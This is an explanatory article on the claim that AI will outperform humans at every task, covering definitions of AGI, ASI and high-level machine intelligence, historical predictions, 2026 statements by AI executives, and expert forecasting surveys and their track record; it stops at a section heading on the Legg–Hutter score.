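# Will AI outperform humans at everything? The claim, its definitions and the objections

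## What the claim says and where it comes from

Many people who build artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines to become better than people at everything people do. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. For decades its proponents were mostly a handful of mathematicians and computer scientists, but in 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies repeated versions of it in public, often with a predicted date. These versions differ more than they seem to. Some speakers mean all work, including manual work, while others mean only what a person can do at a computer. Some compare the machine with an ordinary adult, and others with the best living expert.

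Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, gave one of the bluntest versions of the claim: "AI will be more capable than you, personally, very soon." Werdmuller (2026) quotes the remark in order to reject it in *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon*. Lin was talking to Palisade Research, a US non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, which published the interview on 15 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* (2026). He also used the more exact phrase "broadly superhuman AI", which he defined as AI "as good as or better than the best expert at almost every field". Indulgexpress' *Will humans become permanently unemployable?* lists filmmaking and politics among his examples and gives his forecast as 1.3 years. This definition sets a much higher standard than his first remark,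 because a machine could outdo most people who watched the interview at most things and still fall well short of the best expert in each field. NDTV's *All Humans Will Become Unemployable* makes clear that Lin spoke for himself and not for Anthropic.

### Basic terms

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on data, while ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude first learn by predicting text, and companies then give them tools, such as a web browser, so they can do multi-step tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, though developers disagree about how wide the range is and where the threshold lies. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that far exceeds human performance in nearly all domains.

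A task is an activity whose result someone can judge better or worse, such as translating a page or laying a brick. Whether everything people do is a task in this sense is disputed. Friendship and parenthood are obvious hard cases, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor has challenged the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on this point. The comparator is the human standard the machine is measured against, such as the median adult, a top professional, or a large team of experts with plenty of time.

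### The four parts of the claim

The strong thesis is the claim that for every task people do, machines will do it better than people. In a form that someone could check, it runs:

> For every task in a set T, a machine outperforms a human comparator H on a measure M, at a cost of no more than C.

The claim is not definite enough to test until the speaker specifies T, M, H and C. Translating a forty-page supply contract from German into English is one example of how much the answer depends on them.

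If the task is only to turn German text into English, an AI model can attempt all of it. A legal translator also asks the client what an ambiguous clause was supposed to mean, certifies the translation for a court, and is responsible for any errors. T may contain only the translation of the text, or the whole job. An AI model that translates the text better than a human may still have no way to attempt the certification where a court accepts it only from a sworn human translator.

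How performance is measured matters just as much. German lawyers use the word *grundsätzlich* to mean "as a rule, with exceptions", while in everyday speech it can come close to "absolutely". A machine translation that gets this word wrong may still read very well. Bilingual readers who score for fluency could rank it first, while a lawyer who counts only the errors that change someone's obligations could rank the same translation last.

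The claim is harder to satisfy if H, the comparator, is a specialist with twenty years in contract law than if H is a student with two years of German. H could also be a translator and a lawyer who check each other's drafts, or a translator who uses AI. In the last case, the machine alone has to outperform a person using a machine.

The last part of the comparison is cost. A model may produce the text for very little money, but if a lawyer has to read every line before anyone signs, her fee is part of the cost of using the model and may cancel much of the saving. A company could also run the model a thousand times and have experts pick the best draft, which might yield a superb translation at a price no client would pay. Forecasters who survey AI researchers include cost in the definition of their usual term, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which means unaided machines that do every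 task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The formula includes the word "every", so a single task at which people still beat machines would refute the strong thesis, even if machines do better on average. The formula doesn't specify whether one machine must do all the tasks or a different machine can do each. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, does one thing superbly but cannot write a letter. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls it his favourite example of AI for that reason, R&D World (2026) reports. A large enough collection of such specialists could satisfy the strong thesis without any one of them being an AGI.

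### Could, will, soon and replaced

People who argue about the thesis often mix up four claims: that machines could do everything better, that they will, that they will soon, and that people will then be out of work.

The claim that AI "could" outperform humans at everything is true if no law of nature and no special feature of human beings prevents it. "Will" adds a forecast about human conduct, that somebody will build the machines and nobody will stop them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and the president of OpenAI, accept "could". But in *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI post of 30 November 2026, they proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control by building it. If such limits held, machines might never do everything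 better than humans, even though they could. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman named no first limit and nobody to police it, so it is unclear whether such limits would hold.

The "soon" claim adds a deadline to the "will" claim, so "soon" implies "will", which in turn implies "could". A proof that machines could never do some human task would therefore refute all three claims, while a missed deadline would refute only "soon".

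"Replaced" does not follow from the others. Lin thinks it very likely that nearly everyone will eventually become permanently unemployable, but he expects "a large gap" between when AI can fill every human role and when it does, because companies would first have to develop better robots and then manufacture enough of them. A similar gap already exists in office work. In March 2026 two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, estimated that language models could in theory assist with 94% of tasks in computer and mathematics occupations, while actual use at work covered 33%. They found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations since late 2022, though hiring of younger workers may have slowed. The models on sale by the end of the year were stronger, so these figures are better evidence that a gap exists than of its current size.

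In a survey that NDTV also describes, the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists to suppose that AI comes to surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Under that assumption, they projected that US labour force participation would fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attributed only half of the fall to AI. The strong thesis covers all tasks, not just many, so the economists might have answered differently about it. Still, they evidently did not think that people would stop working once AI surpassed them at many tasks.

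AI can also replace people without outperforming them. Werdmuller denies that AI is better than people but accepts that it may still take their jobs, because it only has to be good enough and cheap enough for employers to profit from switching. A client, for example, may knowingly accept a worse translation of a contract at a hundredth of the price.

### Turing, Good and Simon

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do: be kind, have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, make mistakes, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, use words properly, learn from experience, and do something really new.

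Turing observed that people seldom offered any argument for these claims about what machines can't do. They had seen thousands of machines, nearly all ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and had concluded that machines must be like that. He thought many of the limits came from the tiny memories of the computers of his day. He also argued that machines can make mistakes, since a machine that draws general conclusions from experience will sometimes draw false ones. He said it might be possible to make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream, but that it would be idiotic to try. He suspected that many of the claims were really objections about consciousness, because people who learn how a machine does one of these things tend to find the method too mechanical to count.

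The reply is a good argument against saying that machines will "never" do something, and it applies to newer lists too, such as Werdmuller's, which includes a poem that speaks to the heart. It gives much less support to the claim that AI "will" outperform humans at everything, because people's bad generalisations from the machines of 1950 are no evidence that later machines can do everything. The older list also mixes observable abilities with feelings. People can check whether a machine uses words properly, and today's models do. Test scores can't settle whether a machine enjoys or loves something, because that depends on what it feels, if it feels anything.

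I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the positive definition in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Here T is all intellectual activity and H is the cleverest person. Good didn't specify a measure or a cost, and his definition doesn't cover manual work. He added that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

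Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made a broader prediction in the same year. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". By 1985, when the twenty years were up, programs played strong chess, and "expert systems" gave advice in narrow fields using rules that specialists supplied, but no machine could keep up a casual conversation, tidy a room or produce a usable translation of the contract. Simon had generalised from programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles. Such problems have few rules and a clear end point, while most other work requires everyday knowledge, which turned out to be far harder to get into a computer.

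Simon got the date wrong. His prediction was about what machines would be capable of, and he still expected people to keep jobs in rough physical surroundings and in services that depend on meeting face to face. His error is a reason to distrust deadlines from confident insiders, but it hardly suggests that such machines are impossible.

### What AI leaders said in 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closer than the other company heads to claiming that AI will outperform humans at everything. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, that AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years if the present trend continues, which he called "not certain". Fortune (2026) reported the essay as a forecast of AI as capable as all humans within two years. Amodei was less definite, writing that such AI was possible in one to two years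 but might take considerably longer. His definition of "powerful AI" is also narrower than "everything". The system must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and more skilled than the most capable humans at whatever a person can do through a computer. It has no body, though it could direct robots and laboratory equipment.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, named no tasks. At Davos in January he predicted AI "smarter than any human" by the end of 2026 or, at the latest, 2027, and smarter than all of humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031, according to NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026). The second standard is much higher, because humanity collectively designs aircraft engines, runs hospitals and negotiates treaties, and no single person can do all of that. In July he repeated the five-year forecast to *The Economist*, and Népszava's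 *Elon Musk* (2026) records that he included knowledge, behaviour and culture in the human intelligence that AI would exceed.

Altman has mostly talked about intellect. In February he said that early versions of "true superintelligence" might be a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside, according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. The second claim is about total capacity, so a very large number of middling machines would make it true. In the same speech he came closer to comparing AI with humans by task, describing systems that could outperform human chief executives and leading scientists, and added "We could be wrong", as CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports. By 1 December he was describing OpenAI's next class of models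 as the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). He was more cautious about machines replacing people, saying in February that people seem "hard-wired" to care about other people much more than about machines.

In a spring interview quoted by R&D World, Brockman put himself "70 to 80% there" on AGI. He expected a system within a couple of years that could do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer, though he said it would still be "jagged", meaning far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. In September, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Days earlier Altman, who runs OpenAI with Brockman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails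 new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in February that AGI has to cover the full range of human cognitive abilities. A jagged system, which wins medals at mathematics olympiads but slips on elementary sums, does not meet his definition. Business Standard's *Modern systems good but inconsistent* (2026) reports that he then expected AGI in five to eight years. By October he had cut that to two or three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The cut was larger than the eight months that had passed, so his predicted date for AGI also moved earlier.

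Amodei says "essentially everything" and Lin says "almost every field", while Brockman and Hassabis limit their claims to intellectual or cognitive tasks. Simon's "any work" is broader than any of these. Lin comes closest to it when he describes AI able to replace all humans in all roles.

Nearly all of these speakers have money or careers that depend on AI, and Werdmuller reads Lin's remark, made days before Anthropic's shares went on sale, as a way to make the product look more powerful. The suspicion is fair in general but fits Lin rather badly, since in the same interview he urged AI companies to slow their research to a quarter of its current pace. Marcus's complaint does not depend on anyone's motives. In the summer, Altman and Musk declared that AI had reached the "singularity", the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's improvement of itself. The Week's *Have we reached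 the AI singularity?* reports Marcus's objection that none of the executives making such claims "has actually defined what they mean".

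## How forecasting surveys define machines that beat people at every task

A forecaster who wants hundreds of people to predict when the same event will happen must define that event. The longest-running attempt is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times since 2016, asking researchers who publish at leading AI venues when machines will outdo people at everything. The first round led to the sixteenth most discussed scientific paper of 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

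### The definitions and the exclusion clause

AI Impacts asks about the same idea in two ways, each with a different group of respondents. The task version asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The job version asks about full automation of labor (FAOL), which is reached "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

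In the formula above, T is very wide because it includes roofing and surgery as well as desk work. C is strict because the machine has to be cheaper than the worker. M and H are barely specified. "Better" has no stated measure, and "human workers" could mean average roofers or the best ones, so two researchers who give the same year may be predicting different events.

Respondents also get two instructions. One is "Think feasibility, not adoption", which means that a machine counts if it could do the work, even if no employer ever buys it. The other, the exclusion clause, is "Ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous". The survey's only example is "being accepted as a jury member". The clause excludes aspects of tasks, not whole tasks, so a respondent should still consider whether a machine could weigh testimony better than a juror and ignore only the fact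 that no court would seat it.

The clause about disregarding any advantage that lies in being human itself can exclude a great deal. For example, a hospital chaplain visiting a dying man needs to know the right prayers and notice when he would rather talk about football. A machine could be better or worse than she is at both. But the man may also want the company of somebody who will die one day too, and under the clause, respondents should disregard that advantage. HLMI could therefore exist while patients still, with good reason, preferred the chaplain.

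Humanist critics of AI care a lot about this part of the chaplain's work. In the best-known forecasts of machines beating people at "every task", researchers were instructed to ignore it, so an early date for HLMI is not evidence against these critics. The critics' arguments are also not a reason for researchers to choose a later date, unless the critics think a machine would be bad at the prayers and the football too.

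Respondents decide how far the clause reaches. Someone who excludes only jury service and a few ceremonies is forecasting a harder target than someone who also excludes most of nursing and the teaching of small children. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a survey of the American public, instead asked respondents to ignore tasks "legally or culturally restricted to humans", again with jury service as the example. No law stops a machine from sitting with the dying, so on a narrow reading of this exclusion, the chaplain's whole visit would be among the tasks machines have to perform.

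The clause has been in the survey from the start, and appears in the same words in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, right after the definition of HLMI. But *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reported the results, printed the definition without it, and its abstract refers only to AI "outperforming humans in all tasks". The abstract for the 2023 round has "every possible task". The Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu also left out the clause when it covered the latest round. People who know the survey only from abstracts and news stories will therefore think that researchers forecast something broader than they did.

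### What AI researchers predicted

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. AI Impacts paid respondents and described the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI would not be much more likely to answer. This seems to have worked fairly well, since only about one respondent in ten said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

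The dates that newspapers quote combine the answers of many researchers. Each respondent supplies three points, for example a 10% chance of HLMI by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then average all the curves, year by year. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. In the 2023 survey, that year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. The average curves reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

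The latest round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio.hu reports its forecast dates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
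|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2016, HLMI was forecast to be 45 years away, and by the end of 2024, 18 years away.

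The 2024 answers were more than eighteen months old when they came out, so 2042 is not AI researchers' current estimate. The answers may also never have been typical of the people who build the strongest models. Frontier companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample, so their staff are probably under-represented.

Respondents also disagree much more than a single date suggests. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, pooling the answers about tasks and jobs. A quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. On jobs alone, the answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so few respondents gave an answer near the average. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in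 Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74.

### Why jobs come so much later than tasks

Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the same is true of every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but in every round researchers have predicted that it will arrive more than fifty years later. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, and nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question, though some of the proposed causes are more convincing than others.

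Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so researchers who fear a war or a collapse might give a later date for FAOL. This could explain the whole gap only if researchers thought such a disruption more likely than not within three decades. The 2023 curves give HLMI slightly more than a 50% chance by 2051, and FAOL only 20%. If the assumption about science were the only difference, the chance of reaching 2051 without a major disruption could be no higher than about 40%, because 40% of 50% is already 20%.

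The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated. Then they have to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just pictured such a job will probably give a later date for "all occupations" than somebody who has read the abstract phrase "every task".

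The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) also suggests two possible misreadings. Respondents may answer the FAOL question with the year in which employers will have replaced everyone, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. Or they may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". If researchers overlook physical work in the HLMI question, 2042 is a forecast about desk work and is too early for the event the definition describes.

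The answers also depend on whether AI Impacts asks for years or for probabilities. Half of the respondents name the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The two methods should produce the same forecast, but in 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the second put it 34 years away.

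The raw answers in Adamczewski's tables show the same inconsistency without any curve-fitting. Respondents who were asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 20 years, but those who were asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median answer of 30%. The published date gives both halves of the sample equal weight because nobody knows which way of asking produces more accurate forecasts.

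Adamczewski proposes treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pooling the answers, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. His reason is practical, as articles often report only the earlier date. Of the twenty he checked that cite the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the much later FAOL date. Pooling would stop writers from choosing the figure they like, but it doesn't make the answers consistent. The pooled date of 2073 lies between two dates that cannot both be right, and there is no particular reason to think the truth is in the middle.

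### Easier targets and other panels

HLMI is a stricter standard than most alternatives. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier asked experts about a machine that could do the work of "most human professions" "at least as well" as an ordinary person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. In 2016, Grace and her colleagues deliberately made this definition more demanding by replacing "most" with "every" and "at least as well" with "better", and by adding the condition about cost.

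The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing group of forecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel when AI would reach AGI. It defined AGI as AI that performs at the level of a professional at the 90th percentile on 90% of non-physical tasks, at up to five times what the human would cost. The panellists will decide by vote whether this has happened.

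The experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which makes them earlier than they would otherwise be. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does, believes there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%. The post that announced the medians defines AGI differently in a footnote, and the dates don't apply to that definition.

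These results fit badly with those of AI Impacts. LEAP's AGI doesn't have to do any physical work, can fail at a tenth of non-physical tasks and can cost five times as much as a person. It should therefore arrive well before HLMI, but the LEAP experts gave a later date for it than AI Impacts' respondents had given for HLMI more than a year earlier. The definitions can't explain this, so the likelier causes are that the institute asked different people, phrased the question differently and left the verdict to a vote.

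Like the LEAP survey, the AI Futures survey counts only cognitive tasks, but its median is 2030, twenty years before the LEAP experts' date.

Settling a question by vote is awkward, as the institute had already found in 2025. It had given LEAP members several scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The institute asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario matched reality best, and on average the experts expected 23% to choose the rapid one. The institute then reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance. Critics objected that it had never asked the panel how likely the scenario was, and the institute changed the wording of its report, according to the comments under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the post that launched the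 panel.

The objection was correct, and it matters because two experts with very different expectations of AI could both answer 23%, and readers can't tell from the average which view the experts held. One expert might be sure that AI will fall short of the rapid scenario but expect some colleagues to be easily impressed. Another might think there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone on the panel would agree about it.

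Some researchers think AGI already exists, if it is defined loosely enough. The technology site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks nobody had trained it to do. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said such a system already exists and another 24.3% expected one within two years. The sample is too small to show much about the field as a whole. But it would be very hard to argue that HLMI already exists, since no machine can rewire an old house better and more cheaply than an electrician.

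Suppose a company releases a system that is superb at everything people do at a screen, but it costs twice as much as the workers it would replace and has no robot body. It is not HLMI and does not bring about FAOL, because it costs too much and can't do an electrician's work. Müller and Bostrom's definition has no condition about cost, but the system would probably fail it too, because it requires "most human professions", and those include physical work such as nursing, cooking and building.

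The system would probably count as AGI under LEAP's definition, because it costs twice as much as a human, well under the limit of five times, and does not need a body. LEAP's panellists would still have to vote that it qualifies. It also covers the cognitive tasks that the AI Futures survey counts, as long as those can be done at a screen, and it easily meets the Cybernews definition. If the company then cut the price to a tenth, the system still would not be HLMI, because it could not do an electrician's physical work. If the company instead gave it an excellent robot body and kept the price, it would cost too much to be HLMI. "AGI arrived in 2030" and "HLMI is decades away" could therefore both be true.

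### How accurate the forecasts have been

Nobody can check a forecast for 2042 yet, but the same surveys asked about narrower achievements, some of which have happened. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it within a year. Respondents thought most of the 39 would probably be feasible within ten years.

They expected mathematics to take much longer. They gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems good enough for a top journal within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. A mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. The 2016 respondents had given even longer estimates. They expected AI to take almost 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam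 competition, a student contest whose problems have known solutions, and 43 years to do publishable research in mathematics.

One early success does not refute a forecast, since a 50% chance by 2050 leaves some chance of any earlier year. Still, 2026 is very early for an event that was forecast to be about 27 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that LEAP's experts were still divided in 2025 on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30%.

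The 2023 respondents also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable. They chose computer and mathematical jobs most often, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. This now looks like a poor guess, because Anthropic economists estimate that language models could already assist with nearly every task in computer and mathematical jobs. But it could still be right, since an occupation that is among the first to be mostly automated can also be among the last to be fully automated. The respondents may also have known the difficulties of their own profession much better than those of a plumber.

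Researchers have been too pessimistic about mathematics, but they have sometimes been too optimistic about physical work. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee within about six years. In the autumn of 2023, after that time had passed, respondents still expected it to happen in the future. Judging by their later answers, researchers were also too optimistic in 2016 about many other tasks. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts can compare across the rounds, 15 had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, as did truck driving, surgery and retail sales.

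HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on whichever task takes longest. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis decades earlier than forecast is strong evidence about mathematics, but it gives little direct evidence about when machines will be able to wire a house, which the same respondents put 17 years away in 2023. It is relevant to the date of HLMI mainly if machines that are good at research also speed up work on robots.

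Recent short-range AI forecasts have mostly been too cautious. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed that by July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

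Todd's result counts against preferring superforecasters to AI experts by default, and it makes the executives look slightly better than their critics suggest. But forecasting revenue and test scores over eighteen months is very different from forecasting performance on every task over eighteen years. Someone who correctly predicts next year's FrontierMath score may have no idea when robots will be able to repair a roof.

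Grace and colleagues don't claim much accuracy for their respondents, since the answers differ so much that most must be wrong, and small changes in wording move the averages by decades. They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess. The 50% date for HLMI has become earlier in every round, from 2061 to 2060, 2047 and then 2042. If researchers were making full use of what they knew, each new round should have been about as likely to make the date later as earlier. Four rounds are too few to prove a bias, but together with Todd's scores they suggest that 2042 is more likely to be too late than too early, at least for work that doesn't require a body.

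## How AI developers and theorists define general intelligence

AI companies use their definitions of AGI for purposes other than forecasting, such as telling investors what they hope to build and, in one contract, settling who may profit from it. Theorists have looked for a definition that fits any mind, human or not. The definitions differ in which tasks count, which people the machine is compared with, and how far ahead of them it has to be.

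### From paid work to whole research fields

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition covers only work that somebody would pay for, which some critics say reduces people to their jobs. On its face, it includes roofing as well as programming. The systems must do better than people, not just equal them, but only at "most" of the work, and OpenAI doesn't explain how to measure that. If machines outperformed people at all office work and no manual work, they could meet the definition or fall short depending on whether one counted tasks, hours or wages. The charter also doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random or an average of everybody.

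Fletcher and Khan also discuss leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft used a far more precise test for AGI, $100 billion in profits. The threshold mattered because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. Accountants can check whether a company has met this test, but a company could meet it with a product that does only one thing well.

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid called the levels of AGI, which rates systems on performance and generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the performance thresholds: a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Below these is "Emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person. Generality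 has only two values, narrow and general. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo are Virtuoso but narrow, according to the version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were general but only Emerging.

A general system has to reach its level on most tasks, not all. If that also holds at the grid's highest level, a Superhuman AGI could outperform everyone at most tasks but do worse than a child at a few, and so fail to satisfy the strong thesis.

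In March 2026 a DeepMind team that included Morris proposed a more detailed test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory and social cognition. The team would give the same tasks to the machine and to a large sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then plot where the machine falls among the people on each faculty. In the team's view, a system above the human median on all ten can match at least half of the sample.

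That is too generous, because the system beats half of people on each faculty, but not the same half every time. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be below the machine on all of them (one half to the tenth power). Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be higher, but still less than half. Likewise, a machine at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would lose on at least one of them to somewhere between 1% and 10% of people. In a country with 50 million such adults, at least half a million would beat the machine at something.

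*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Bengio and Marcus. They score an AI out of ten on each of ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

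Since no ability can earn more than ten points, the total can't show how far ahead of people a machine is. The test covers mathematics only up to calculus, and GPT-5 already had full marks in it, so a later model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in mathematics. A perfect total is also harder to reach than the definition suggests, because it requires mastery of all ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this describes a "highly proficient" person, not just anyone with a degree.

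"A Definition of AGI" leaves economic value out of its definition because even a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks more effectively and affordably than people, making human labour economically obsolete. Unlike AGI, Replacement AI has to do physical tasks. It is close to what the surveys call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

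Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a low threshold for AGI and an extremely high one for ASI in *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind report. They define AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, since current models already are. They also equate it with the "Competent" level of the grid, but that level refers to skilled adults, a much higher standard. The median adult can't read German and would score nothing on the supply contract, while the median translator of German would produce a usable draft.

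Their ASI has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and work perhaps ten times faster or more. The group is about the size of an entire research field or a large corporation. These hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could spend the decade building an ASI to solve the problem, and no machine could ever count as better than people.

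Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as a system whose performance would not change if a large group of people were added to it. They decided against this, partly because people would still have to steer the system towards results they value. A machine that equalled human experts in every field without surpassing them would fall between their definitions of AGI and ASI.

| Definition | Tasks | Human comparator | Threshold |
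|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans", unspecified | Better |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Most tasks | Skilled adults | At least the median |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | At least equal on all ten |
| Replacement AI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Almost all tasks, including physical ones | Human workers | Better and cheaper |
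| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks | The median human | Roughly equal |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | Better, and perhaps ten times faster |

The definitions of replacement AI and ASI come closest to the strong thesis, but even they require only "almost all" or "virtually all" tasks. A company could therefore truthfully announce AGI under any of these definitions while people remained better than its machine at many things.

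### The Legg–Hutter score

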